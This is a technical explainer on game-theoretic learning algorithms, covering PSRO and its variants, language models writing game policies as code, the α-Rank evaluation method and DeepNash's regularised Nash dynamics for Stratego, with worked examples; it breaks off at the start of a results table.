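*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, the 2019 paper that described cycles in self-play, proposed the rectified Nash response. Each policy that has weight in the equilibrium trains only against the opponents it beats or ties with. A policy that plays like rock would practise against rock and scissors but not paper. This is meant to produce specialists with different strengths instead of many similar all-rounders. But according to Bighashdel and colleagues, later work found no clear link between payoff-based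 measures of diversity, including the 2019 paper's, and how well a population approximates an equilibrium.

### Cutting the cost

PSRO's running time goes into playing games, either to fill in the meta-game or to train best responses. With *n* players and *M* policies each, the meta-game has *M*ⁿ cells. When each player adds an *M*-th policy, the number of new cells is

$$M^n-(M-1)^n.$$

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulation is PSRO's main bottleneck. In their example, four players each go from nine policies to ten, which adds 10,000 − 6,561 = 3,439 cells to the payoff table. Simulating 1,000 games per new cell takes about 3.4 million games, while training a best response usually takes only about 10,000.

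The gap depends heavily on the settings. With two players instead of four, the same formula gives 19 new cells, or 19,000 games. Lanctot and colleagues used between 25,000 and 250,000 games to train a best response in Leduc poker, so training would take more games than simulation there, at least in early rounds. By round 100, a two-player meta-game needs 199 new cells, or 199,000 games, and simulation may well take more games than training again. With many players, it almost certainly would.

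*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) introduces Mixed-Oracles, a method that reduces the amount of training PSRO needs. PSRO keeps training against the same opponents. If the meta-solver puts weight on five old policies and one new one, PSRO has to learn from scratch how to beat all six. Mixed-Oracles trains only against the newest policy. It keeps the Q-values from each training run, which estimate how much each action will earn against that opponent. It then averages the Q-values using the meta-solver's weights and plays the action with the highest average.

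For example, rock, paper and scissors earn 0, 1 and −1 against rock, and −1, 0 and 1 against paper. If the opponent plays rock and paper equally often, the averages are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so paper is the best response. In a longer game, averaging is only an approximation, because the weights stay fixed during play and the combined policy doesn't use the opponent's early moves to work out which opponent it is facing.

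In a two-player game about harvesting apples that regrow, Mixed-Oracles needed about half as many rounds as PSRO and a quarter of the training. Players could gain about 30% less by deviating from its solution than from PSRO's, although Smith and colleagues considered only deviations to policies from their own experiments. On Leduc poker, Mixed-Oracles found a comparable solution with far less training. A related method, Mixed-Opponents, averages the Q-values of the opponent's policies to create one new opponent to train against. It also works with more than two players, and in a three-player version of the apple game it matched PSRO in half the time.

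NeuPL, a method from 2022, stores the whole population in a single neural network, with an extra input that selects which policy to play. The policies share the network, so skills they all need, such as moving around the map, carry over from one to the next. Bighashdel and colleagues describe an extension that trains the network against random mixtures of the population so that it can later respond to new mixtures.

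Other methods remove the meta-game. Anytime PSRO is a step toward this, since it learns the weights from training games rather than from a payoff table. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that carries the weights over from round to round and trains several best responses in parallel. Zhou and colleagues report that it ran 50 times faster than existing PSRO methods on Kuhn and Leduc poker, with similar exploitability. Some of that speedup probably comes from the parallel training rather than from skipping simulation.

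Liu and colleagues add a limit on the size of the population. As the population grows, the learner plays fewer training games against each opponent, so its skill and the estimates of which policies beat which both get worse. Their method keeps a window of about 30 policies and discards one whenever it adds another.

To decide which policy to discard, the method builds a rough payoff table from the results of the training games. It computes an equilibrium of the table, sets aside all the policies that have weight in it, computes another equilibrium among the rest, and so on. It then discards the policy with the least weight in the last group. It doesn't discard the policy with the lowest average payoff because that policy might be the only one that beats the strongest policy.

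| Game | Running time of PSRO relative to the windowed method |
|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2.6 |
| Goofspiel, two players | 1.8 |
| Goofspiel, three players | 6.2 |

The windowed method also performed better than PSRO in all three games, but Liu and colleagues chose its other components separately for each game after finding that some didn't help. Without an accurate meta-game, it is also harder to say what the final policy should be. Liu and colleagues take the final weights from the rough table, whose entries include games from when the newer policy was still learning.

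Most public implementations of PSRO carry the optimiser's internal state from one round to the next. Resetting it each round generally improved the results.

### Games where both players can gain

Most of these fixes assume two players with opposed interests. A general-sum game can have several equilibria, and PSRO with a Nash meta-solver may train all the players for the wrong one.

Marris and colleagues proposed Joint PSRO in 2021, which uses correlated equilibria instead. In a correlated equilibrium, a coordinator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player privately what to do, and no player can gain by disobeying. The couple who disagree about film and football could toss a coin to choose the event and go together. Each would average 1.5, compared with 2/3 in the equilibrium where they randomise separately. In Joint PSRO, the meta-solver puts weights on combinations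 of policies, and new policies train against opponents drawn together from those combinations. Bighashdel and colleagues report a proof that the method converges to a correlated equilibrium or a weaker form of one.

A game can have many correlated equilibria too. Joint PSRO picks the one that spreads its probability most evenly, as measured by one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. There is always exactly one such equilibrium, but it may not be a good one for the players. In the film-or-football game, the couple go to different events 14 times out of 34, and each gets an average payoff of 0.88. That is better than randomising separately but much worse than the coin toss. The players also still need the coordinator when they play, because their choices are no longer correlated if each draws a policy alone.

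### Language models that write policies

The oracles described so far produce neural networks, which are hard to inspect. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind replaced the learning step with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes each policy as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules, the interface the program has to use, and either the opponents' source code or a summary of how they play. The model then writes a program to beat them. An earlier system, LLM-PSRO, had done this by sampling several programs and keeping the best.

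Hennes and colleagues compared three ways of getting a good program. In the first, the model wrote it in one attempt. In the second, the model rewrote a losing program up to ten times, seeing the score after each attempt. In the third, AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary search system, had the model modify many programs in parallel and kept favouring the high scorers.

They ran each version for 20 rounds on rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws, then tested the resulting mixtures against 43 hand-written programs, including entries from past competitions. The table shows points per match.

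| Player | Average result | Loss to its worst opponent | Average minus worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, one attempt | 130 | 67 | 64 |
| Code, with rewriting | 160 | 38 | 122 |
| Code, with AlphaEvolve | 51 | 25 | 25 |
| PSRO with neural networks | −109 | 423 | −532 |
| Regret minimiser, trained by self-play | 165 | 16 | 149 |
| Language model choosing each throw (27 billion parameters) | 193 | 67 | 126 |
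| Language model choosing each throw (70 billion parameters) | 201 | 46 | 155 |

The programs did far better than PSRO with neural networks, but that was a weak baseline, because the networks did much worse than a player who throws at random, who would average about zero. The regret minimiser, whose result comes from a 2023 study, beat every version of the new method on both measures. Once written, the programs need no model calls, while a language model that chooses each throw needs 1,000 per match.

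The model may have seen rock-paper-scissors strategies in its training data, but an experiment suggests that this doesn't fully explain the programs' performance. Programs written without any information about the opponents averaged a respectable 135 points, but their worst loss was 614. Knowing the current opponents made the programs much more robust.

In Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version averaged 49 chips per 100-hand match across three opponents: an equilibrium policy computed with a faster form of CFR, a player who always calls and one who always folds. The equilibrium policy averaged 40. The programs gained most from the player who always calls, against whom they learned to bet only with strong hands. Their worst result was a loss of 4.4 chips per match to the equilibrium policy. Playing the equilibrium policy is a weak test of exploitability, because a best response trained against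 these programs might win much more.

The code does show how the policies work. One poker program estimates how often the opponent folds to calculate whether a raise is worthwhile. The best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next throw and weights their votes by the fifth power of their recent scores. Someone who has read all of that program's code may still find it hard to predict its next throw. Hennes and colleagues inspected the programs but didn't test whether other people could predict or correct them more easily than a neural network.

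It is not yet known whether the method can handle a game like Stratego, because descriptions of the positions and opponents might not fit in a prompt. In a follow-up, *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had language models write search procedures that work across many games, along with separate code for each game's rules.

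## How does α-Rank compare agents when each can be beaten?

After running PSRO, a researcher has a table of results for many agents and often no obvious winner. A common way to rank them is the Elo system, invented for chess, which gives each player a rating and predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. These predictions can fail when agents beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one program always plays rock, another paper and a third scissors, and they meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings. Elo then predicts an even contest between any two of them, although one always wins. Adding copies of a weak agent can also inflate the ratings of the agents that beat it.

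A Nash equilibrium of the payoff table accounts for cycles, but outside two-player zero-sum games it can be hard to compute and there may be several. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) instead models agents spreading through a population by imitation, and scores each agent by the share of time the population spends using it.

### From a table of results to a ranking

In a two-player game where both players have the same role, there is one population of *m* individuals, who all use the same agent at first. Then one individual, the mutant, switches to another agent at random. From then on, individuals meet in pairs and sometimes copy each other, and they are more likely to copy someone who earns more. Eventually the mutant's agent either takes over the population or disappears. Mutations are so rare that this always happens before the next one. The probability of a takeover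 is

$$\rho = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

where Δ is the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the individuals it is trying to displace, and α sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. If Δ is zero, the probability is 1/*m*, which is pure luck.

Suppose a paper player appears in a population of 50 rock players. Paper earns 1 against rock and rock earns −1 against paper, so the payoff difference Δ is 2. With α = 0.1, paper has an 18% chance of taking over the population, compared with 2% for a mutant that earns the same payoff as the others. A rock player that appears in a population of paper players has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking over.

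If the players have different roles, or there are more than two, each player gets a separate population. A profile is a list with one agent for each player, and the process moves from profile to profile as one population at a time changes its agent. Δ is then the change in that player's payoff while the others stay as they are. If player *k* has *n*ₖ agents to choose from, the probability of moving from profile *s* to a profile *s′* that differs for one player is

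$$C(s,s') = \frac{\rho(s,s')}{\sum_k (n_k-1)}.$$

The denominator is the number of switches a mutant could try. The process changes at most one player's agent at a time, and it stays where it is when no takeover happens.

These probabilities form a transition matrix, *C*. Every takeover has some chance of happening, so the process can get from any profile to any other, and in the long run it spends a fixed share of its time in each. α-Rank uses these shares as its scores. Together they form the stationary distribution, the only set of probabilities π for which π*C* = π.

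### Where the process ends up

As α grows, the probability of a takeover approaches 1 for switches that raise a player's payoff and 0 for switches that lower it, so the process almost always moves to profiles where the player who switched is better off. It eventually enters a group of profiles that lead to one another but not to any outside the group, which Omidshafiei and colleagues call a Markov–Conley chain. The chain is partly named after the mathematician Charles Conley, who proved that the states of any dynamical system divide into those it keeps returning to and those it only passes through.

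A Markov–Conley chain with a single profile is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by switching strategies. A larger chain contains cycles. Profiles outside every chain score zero.

Some games have several chains. If α were infinite, the process would never leave the first chain it entered, and the scores would depend on where it started. α therefore has to be large but finite. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small value and increasing it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

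### Two small examples

Add a fourth agent to rock-paper-scissors that loses to the other three. With four agents, a mutant can try three switches, each with probability 1/3. For large α, the transition probabilities are:

| From | To rock | To paper | To scissors | To the fourth agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Paper** | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
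| **Fourth agent** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A population that leaves the fourth agent never returns to it. Rock, paper and scissors score 1/3 each, and the fourth agent scores 0.

Adding copies of the fourth agent would not change the other scores, which is an improvement on Elo, but adding copies of an agent in the cycle does change them. For example, adding a second rock to ordinary rock-paper-scissors makes paper look twice as good as scissors. Paper scores 0.4, while scissors and each rock score 0.2.

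The scores also don't depend on the size of a win when α is large. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, in which the equilibrium is to play rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. α-Rank still gave each move a score of 1/3.

The other example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
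|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

From mutual cooperation, either player gains 2 by defecting. The player who still cooperates then gains 1 by defecting too. After that neither can gain by switching, so mutual defection gets all the weight, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A high score means that a profile tends to persist, not that it is good for the players or that anyone should choose it. Omidshafiei and colleagues call the method descriptive rather than prescriptive.

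This also limits what α-Rank can do about multiple equilibria. In the film-or-football game, it gives half the weight to both people going to the film and half to both going to football. This solution is unique, but the couple can't use it to choose between the two outings.

### The original experiments

| Game | What Omidshafiei and colleagues ranked | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 7 versions of AlphaGo | 1.0 |
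| Chess | 56 snapshots of AlphaZero from one training run | 0.39, 0.22, 0.19 |
| Simulated football, two a side | 10 agents | 0.42, 0.17, 0.16 |
| Kuhn poker, three players | 64 profiles, from 4 policies per player | 0.22, 0.14, 0.12 |
| Kuhn poker, four players | 256 profiles, from 4 policies per player | 0.08, 0.07, 0.07 |
| Leduc poker | 9 profiles, from 3 policies per player | 1.0 |

The seven versions of AlphaGo were easy to rank because there were no cycles among them, and the full version got all the weight. In chess, the last snapshot ranked first, but more training didn't always help. A snapshot from 86% of the way through training ranked fifth, ahead of three taken between 88% and 94%.

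The football agents are a better test because they had many cycles. α-Rank gave some weight to six of the ten. The agents' developers had already picked out the top three as the strongest, but had not included the other three in that group.

The Kuhn poker policies came from successive rounds of fictitious play, starting with random play in round 0. With three players, the profile in which everyone used the latest policy ranked second. With four, the weight was spread so widely that the top profile had only 8%. In Leduc poker, where the policies came from PSRO, all the weight went to the pair from the earliest round, which means neither player could gain by switching alone to a later policy.

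These experiments show that α-Rank can be computed for quite different games and gives plausible results. They are weaker evidence that its rankings are right, because there was no independent correct ranking to compare them with.

### How large is the table?

Like PSRO's meta-game, the payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, because *N* players with *k* agents each have *k*ᴺ profiles. Omidshafiei and colleagues called α-Rank tractable because its running time is polynomial in the number of profiles. Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, object that the real input is the list of *N* × *k* agents, and that the running time is exponential in the size of that list. They argue that, by the same reasoning, finding the shortest route through a set of cities would be easy if every possible route were already listed. They report that the α-Rank researchers replied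 that the input is the payoff table. On that definition the original claim is correct, but someone still has to fill in the payoffs for all *k*ᴺ profiles.

Yang and colleagues estimate that just building the transition matrix for 20 players with 8 agents each would cost about a trillion dollars. This seems to be a mistake, since their own operation count and hardware prices give about $72,000. The objection still holds, because there are about 10¹⁸ profiles, and playing each one once at a million games per second would take more than 36,000 years.

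Their alternative, α^α-Rank, avoids storing the matrix by starting with a guess at the stationary distribution and improving it step by step. Each step picks a random profile and adjusts the guess so that the flows into and out of that profile are closer to balancing. Another version starts with a few agents per player and adds best responses to the current top profile, much like double oracle. In a driving simulation with five cars and five policies per car, both versions found the profile that Yang and colleagues knew to be best, in which everyone drives sensibly. Their largest test had about 33 million profiles, but the worst-case running time is still exponential.

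### Noisy results and the choice of α

The payoffs in a real table are averages over a limited number of games. For large α, only the direction of each comparison matters, so a tiny error can reverse a step in the process and change the ranking completely. Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, proved that the ranking is exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of games per profile exceeds

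$$\frac{8M^2}{g^2}\,\log\frac{2|S|N}{\delta}.$$

Here payoffs lie between −*M* and *M*, *g* is the smallest payoff difference that any switch makes, |*S*| is the number of profiles and *N* is the number of players. With ten agents, two players, payoffs between −1 and 1, a smallest difference of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 7,200 games per profile. A smallest difference of 0.01 requires 100 times as many. Fewer games may be enough in practice. With finite α, Rowland and colleagues needed around 1,000 games per profile to rank the football agents and three-player Kuhn poker policies reasonably accurately.

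The ResponseGraphUCB algorithm concentrates games on comparisons that are still uncertain. It keeps a confidence interval for each payoff, and a comparison is settled once the two intervals no longer overlap. The football table required 900 comparisons, and the stricter versions of the algorithm reached their limit of 100,000 games before settling them all. No number of games can settle a comparison between two payoffs that are exactly equal.

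Lowering α makes the ranking less sensitive to noise, but it also changes what the ranking measures. When α is close to zero, all agents score about the same. At intermediate values, the size of each win affects the scores.

Even when α is high, the result can depend on how one handles the limit as α grows. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching pairs are equilibria. With populations of 50 and α = 0.1, the pair in which both choose A gets about 99% of the weight, because a player loses more by leaving it, and its share rises further as α grows. Some implementations instead make α infinite and give every switch that lowers a player's payoff the same small probability, so each equilibrium gets half the weight. Anyone who publishes an α-Rank table should therefore report which version they used and how the scores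 change with α.

### α-Rank inside PSRO

α-Rank is an obvious choice of meta-solver for PSRO in games with many players, since it always gives a single answer without computing an equilibrium. But Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, found that it doesn't work reliably with ordinary best responses. The following table uses specific numbers in their counterexample. Both players choose from the same five policies, and each entry is the row player's payoff.

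| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| **B** | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| **C** | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| **D** | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| **X** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X narrowly beats every other strategy, so α-Rank would give it all the weight if it were in the population. Suppose PSRO starts with C. The best response to C is D, which gets all the weight in the next round. The best response to D is A, and the best response to A is B. With all four in the population, α-Rank gives A, B, C and D weights of 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (Muller and colleagues print 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which isn't a stationary distribution of this game, but their argument works with either set.) Against this mixture, C earns an average of 38.7, almost entirely from its huge win over B, while X earns 0.1. The best response is therefore C, which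 is already in the population, so PSRO stops without finding X.

The problem is that α-Rank depends only on who wins, while a best response also depends on the margin. Muller and colleagues replaced the best response with a preference-based one, which maximises the total weight of the opponents it beats. By this measure, A scores 0.3, B and C score 0.4 each, D scores 0.2 and X scores 1, so PSRO adds X.

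For two-player games with identical roles, PSRO with this oracle provably always reaches the game's Markov–Conley chain, though it may find only part of it. With separate populations for each player, it can fail to reach any chain. It always finds a complete chain if the oracle can return only policies not yet in the population.

The new oracle is harder to use in large games because reinforcement learning normally maximises average payoff, not the share of opponents beaten. The two goals are equivalent in two-player games with identical roles where the only results are a win or a loss, but not in poker, where the number of chips matters. Muller and colleagues tested the oracle on random games small enough to compute it exactly, with up to five players and 30 policies each. It found more of the profiles in the Markov–Conley chains than ordinary best responses did.

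The poker experiments used ordinary best responses again. In two-player Kuhn poker, α-Rank reduced NashConv about as fast as an exact Nash meta-solver. In three-player Leduc poker, where the researchers considered exact Nash impractical, α-Rank was faster than both equal weights and the meta-solver based on replicator dynamics from the original PSRO paper. So α-Rank can be useful for choosing training opponents even when the convergence proofs don't apply.

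### Use since 2025

At least three papers have used α-Rank since 2025, each as an off-the-shelf way to analyse results.

Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, ranked pairs of agents that work together to colour a grid, trying to give neighbouring regions different colours. The agents used 11 styles of play, such as preferring warm colours or regions with few neighbours. The top pair had 42% of the weight at α = 2 and all of it at α = 10. This result is hard to interpret. A pair that keeps all the weight as α grows should be a Nash equilibrium, but this one isn't among the two that Koliou and Vouros list. The same pair with the players swapped should rank equally high, since the players have the same role, but it is missing from the top six. The payoffs differ by only a few hundredths, so noise may have affected the ranking, even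 with 5,000 games per pair.

In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play a persuasion game. A sender describes something, such as a used car or an insurance claim, and a receiver can check some statements at a cost. In the version with 24 facts to describe, no pairing was stable. The best sender alternated between Grok 4.1 Fast and Kimi K2 Thinking as the receiver changed between GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Mahmud and colleagues found this cycle in the payoff table, then confirmed it with α-Rank. They also reported average payoffs and an Elo-like rating. Other researchers rate language models with equilibrium-based methods.

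Li and colleagues used α-Rank to compare 16 algorithms written by language models within each game, then combined the rankings across games with a voting-based method. Since the algorithms can play from any seat, the order of the players doesn't matter, which reduces the table for a four-player game from 65,536 profiles to 3,876. They ran about 17,100 matches for each game with three or four players. With four players, that is only four or five matches per profile, far too few to tell similar algorithms apart. Errors in the rankings for individual games may partly cancel out in the combined ranking, and about 87% of the benchmark consists of two-player games, where each pair played at least 100 matches.

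## How did DeepNash learn Stratego without search?

DeepNash, the Stratego program that DeepMind presented in 2022, has a single policy, whereas PSRO and α-Rank work with a collection of policies. DeepNash's policy is stored in a neural network that improved by playing billions of games against itself. Plain self-play tends to cycle through strategies in games with hidden information. To prevent this, DeepMind used regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), a learning rule that penalises a player for moving away from a reference policy (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

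### The game

Stratego is a war game for two players on a ten-by-ten board with two lakes that no piece can enter. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the nearest four rows, then they take turns moving one piece. Most pieces move one square forwards, backwards or sideways. Scouts can cross any number of empty squares in a straight line, and Bombs and the Flag never move. Moving onto an enemy piece starts a battle, which reveals both pieces to both players. The higher rank usually wins, and equal ranks eliminate each other. However, the Spy, the weakest piece, captures the 10 (the Marshal) if the Spy attacks, and a Bomb beats every attacker except a Miner. A player wins by capturing the Flag or by leaving the opponent with no legal move.

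Stratego's game tree has about 10⁵³⁵ nodes, compared with 10³⁶⁰ for Go, according to DeepMind's announcement of DeepNash, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022). But the main obstacle is that AlphaZero's kind of search looks ahead from a known position, and a Stratego player doesn't know the position. Poker programs get around this by keeping track of every hand that a player might hold. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, point out that the computation this requires grows with the number of possibilities. Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10³³ ways.

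Stratego games last for hundreds of moves, so a piece revealed early may not matter until much later. Before DeepNash, Stratego programs had struggled to get beyond amateur level.

### Why learning goes round in circles

The replicator dynamics, which the original PSRO used to weight its population, can also train a policy directly, with single actions taking the place of whole policies:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt}=\pi(a)\,\big[Q(a)-V\big].$$

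Here *Q*(*a*) is the average payoff from action *a* against the opponent's current policy, and *V* is the average payoff from the player's current policy.

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which this goes wrong. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they don't. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half of the time. If the first player shows heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the dynamics are

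$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p(1-p)(4q-2),\qquad \frac{dq}{dt}=q(1-q)(2-4p).$$

Suppose both players start at 0.9. The second player is losing and shifts towards tails. Once *q* falls below 0.5, tails becomes the better choice for the first player too. When *p* in turn falls below 0.5, the second player shifts back towards heads, and the cycle continues.

The players never get any closer to equilibrium, because the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*) stays constant. It starts at 0.0081 and would have to rise to 1/16 for them to reach equilibrium, so they circle forever, with each probability swinging between about 0.03 and 0.97.

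Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that the same thing happens in two-player zero-sum games with many turns and hidden information, provided the equilibrium gives every action some probability. Their proof shows that, in suitable coordinates, the dynamics preserve volume. A cloud of starting points can change shape as it moves but can't shrink, so the points can't all converge on the equilibrium. The paths also stay within a bounded region. Together, these facts imply that almost every path keeps coming back arbitrarily close to its starting point, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

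That is the behaviour in continuous time, but a computer has to take finite steps, which can make the policies drift away from equilibrium. The average of the policies over time still approaches equilibrium, as in CFR, but R-NaD is designed to make the latest policy converge, so it needs no averaging.

### Regularised Nash dynamics

R-NaD repeats three steps:

1. Give each player a reference policy, π_reg, and change the payoffs. Whenever a player chooses action *a*, that player pays the other η·log(π(*a*)/π_reg(*a*)).
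2. Run the replicator dynamics on the changed game until the policies stop moving. This is the fixed point.
3. Make the fixed point the new reference and go back to step 1.

If *i* is one player and −*i* the other, player *i*'s payoff in the changed game is

$$r^i(a^i,a^{-i})-\eta\log\frac{\pi^i(a^i)}{\pi^i_{\text{reg}}(a^i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi^{-i}(a^{-i})}{\pi^{-i}_{\text{reg}}(a^{-i})}.$$

A player who chooses an action twice as often as the reference policy does loses 0.69η of reward each time, and one who chooses it half as often gains 0.69η. On average, these adjustments lower the player's reward unless its policy is the same as the reference policy, in which case they are zero.

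The game stays zero-sum because each player's penalty is added to the opponent's reward. Perolat, Munos and colleagues also studied a penalty that the opponent doesn't receive. That version works in a wider class of games, but it divides the penalty by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves allow play to reach the current position. In a long game this probability is often tiny, so the penalty can be very large and hard to estimate from sampled games. The zero-sum version is more practical for long games because it doesn't need this division.

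In matching pennies, one can find the fixed point from two equations:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\text{reg}}}{1-p_{\text{reg}}}+\frac{4q-2}{\eta},\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q}=\log\frac{q_{\text{reg}}}{1-q_{\text{reg}}}+\frac{2-4p}{\eta}.$$

In both equations, the last term is the advantage of heads over tails divided by η, so a large η keeps the policy close to the reference. With η = 1 and both references at 0.9, the solution is about (0.93, 0.61). Using each solution as the next reference gives:

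| Round | *p* | *q* | Distance from equilibrium | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting reference | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The policies still circle the equilibrium, but now they spiral in towards (0.5, 0.5). The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the equilibrium to the current policies, summed over the two players. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The distance falls in every round, even in round 2, when NashConv rises slightly. Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved that it must fall each round by at least the KL divergence between the new fixed point and the old one.

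A large η makes the policies settle quickly within a round, because the distance to the fixed point shrinks at least as fast as *e*^(−η*t*). But they settle close to the old reference, so more rounds are needed. With η = 0.2, the value in the DeepNash paper's matching pennies example, the references above would lead to (0.63, 0.42) in the first round.

### What the proofs cover

Within a round, the players' policies converge in every two-player zero-sum game with imperfect information, as long as the players learn in continuous time from exact payoffs. In a game with many turns, the guaranteed speed of convergence also depends on how often play reaches each information set, so policies may settle very slowly in situations that rarely arise.

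The proof that successive fixed points lead to an equilibrium of the original game covers fewer cases. For games with many turns, Perolat, Munos and colleagues proved it for the divided penalty, and only if every equilibrium gives every action some probability. Even Kuhn poker doesn't meet this condition, because a player with the highest card never folds at equilibrium. They conjectured that the result holds without the condition.

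They then tested the idea on versions of Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Goofspiel and Liar's Dice with 12 to 24,576 information sets. In Leduc poker, they trained neural networks and gradually lowered η from 1 instead of changing the reference. The best run ended at η = 0.05 with a NashConv of 0.10, compared with a published 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play. Training sometimes diverged when the final η was smaller. Changing the reference periodically worked even when η was very high, which made the method less sensitive to the choice of η.

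No proof guarantees that a neural network learning Stratego from sampled games will get close to an equilibrium, so whether DeepNash does is an empirical question. It is hard to answer because Stratego is too large to calculate exploitability exactly.

### From equations to a neural network

The input to DeepNash's network is a grid showing the player's own pieces, what both sides' pieces could be according to public information, and the last 40 moves. One of the network's four outputs estimates the expected result of the game. The other three give probabilities for where to place pieces during setup, which piece to move, and where to move it.

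Training replaces the exact quantities in R-NaD with estimates. Copies of the network play each other, and an estimator called v-trace uses the results to estimate the value of positions and moves. The copies are slightly out of date, so v-trace gives more weight to moves that the current policy would make more often than they did, and less to moves it would make less often. A cap on the weights stops a few unusual moves from dominating the estimate. The payoffs include the R-NaD penalty, which uses a frozen earlier network as its reference. After a set number of training steps, a newer network gradually replaces that reference, even if the policy has not fully settled.

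The policy update itself is neural replicator dynamics (NeuRD), which Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*. A policy network usually computes a score for each action and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. In the simplest case, an ordinary policy-gradient method changes the score of action *a* in proportion to

$$\pi(a)\,\big[Q(a)-V\big],$$

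while NeuRD leaves out the factor π(*a*):

$$Q(a)-V.$$

Suppose an action has a probability of 1%, but a change in the opponent's play has just made it the best choice. The policy gradient raises its score 100 times more slowly than NeuRD does. This matters in self-play, where the opponent keeps changing and a move that used to be bad may now be good. NeuRD's changes to the scores are equivalent to running the replicator dynamics on the probabilities.

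Hennes, Morrill and colleagues demonstrated the problem in matching pennies, against an opponent who shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They also gave the learner a third action that always loses. The policy gradient's total regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Hedge, a classic algorithm that is identical to NeuRD in this simple setting, had nearly constant regret.

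NeuRD has drawbacks. The scores can grow without limit, so the algorithm has to block updates that would push a score outside a set range. NeuRD's updates are also noisier than the policy gradient's when the program learns from sampled actions. An action with a probability of 1% appears in only about one sample in 100, so the program has to multiply its update by 100. The factor π(*a*) cancels this correction in the policy gradient, but NeuRD doesn't have that factor. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) explain this problem in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* and propose a compromise between the two updates that limits the noise.

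For a policy stored in a table, NeuRD guarantees only that the average policy converges, which is the limitation R-NaD was meant to remove. DeepNash combines the two methods. NeuRD responds quickly to changes in the opponent, and R-NaD's penalty damps the resulting cycles.

DeepMind trained DeepNash on 1,024 nodes of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. Sokota and colleagues, drawing partly on a conversation with the DeepNash paper's corresponding author, report that training took two to three months and about 5.5 billion games. They estimate that it would have cost roughly $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

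### Fixes at play time

A trained network rarely gives a bad move a probability of exactly zero, so the risk of a serious blunder grows over a long game. If the risk is 0.5% on each turn, the chance of at least one blunder in 200 turns is 63%. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned the policy towards the end of training to make very unlikely moves even less likely. During play, the program also discards moves whose probability is below a threshold and rounds the remaining probabilities.

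The developers added hand-written rules to correct remaining mistakes. One of them looks two steps ahead, so DeepNash does use a little search, but this affected fewer than 1.5% of turns. For almost every move, the program runs the network and picks a move at random according to the resulting probabilities. It doesn't list every position the opponent might have or adapt its network to the opponent during or between games.

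### Results against programs and people

DeepMind first tested DeepNash against eight existing Stratego programs, including several winners of the Computer Stratego World Championship.

| Opponent | Games | DeepNash's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 30 | 100% |
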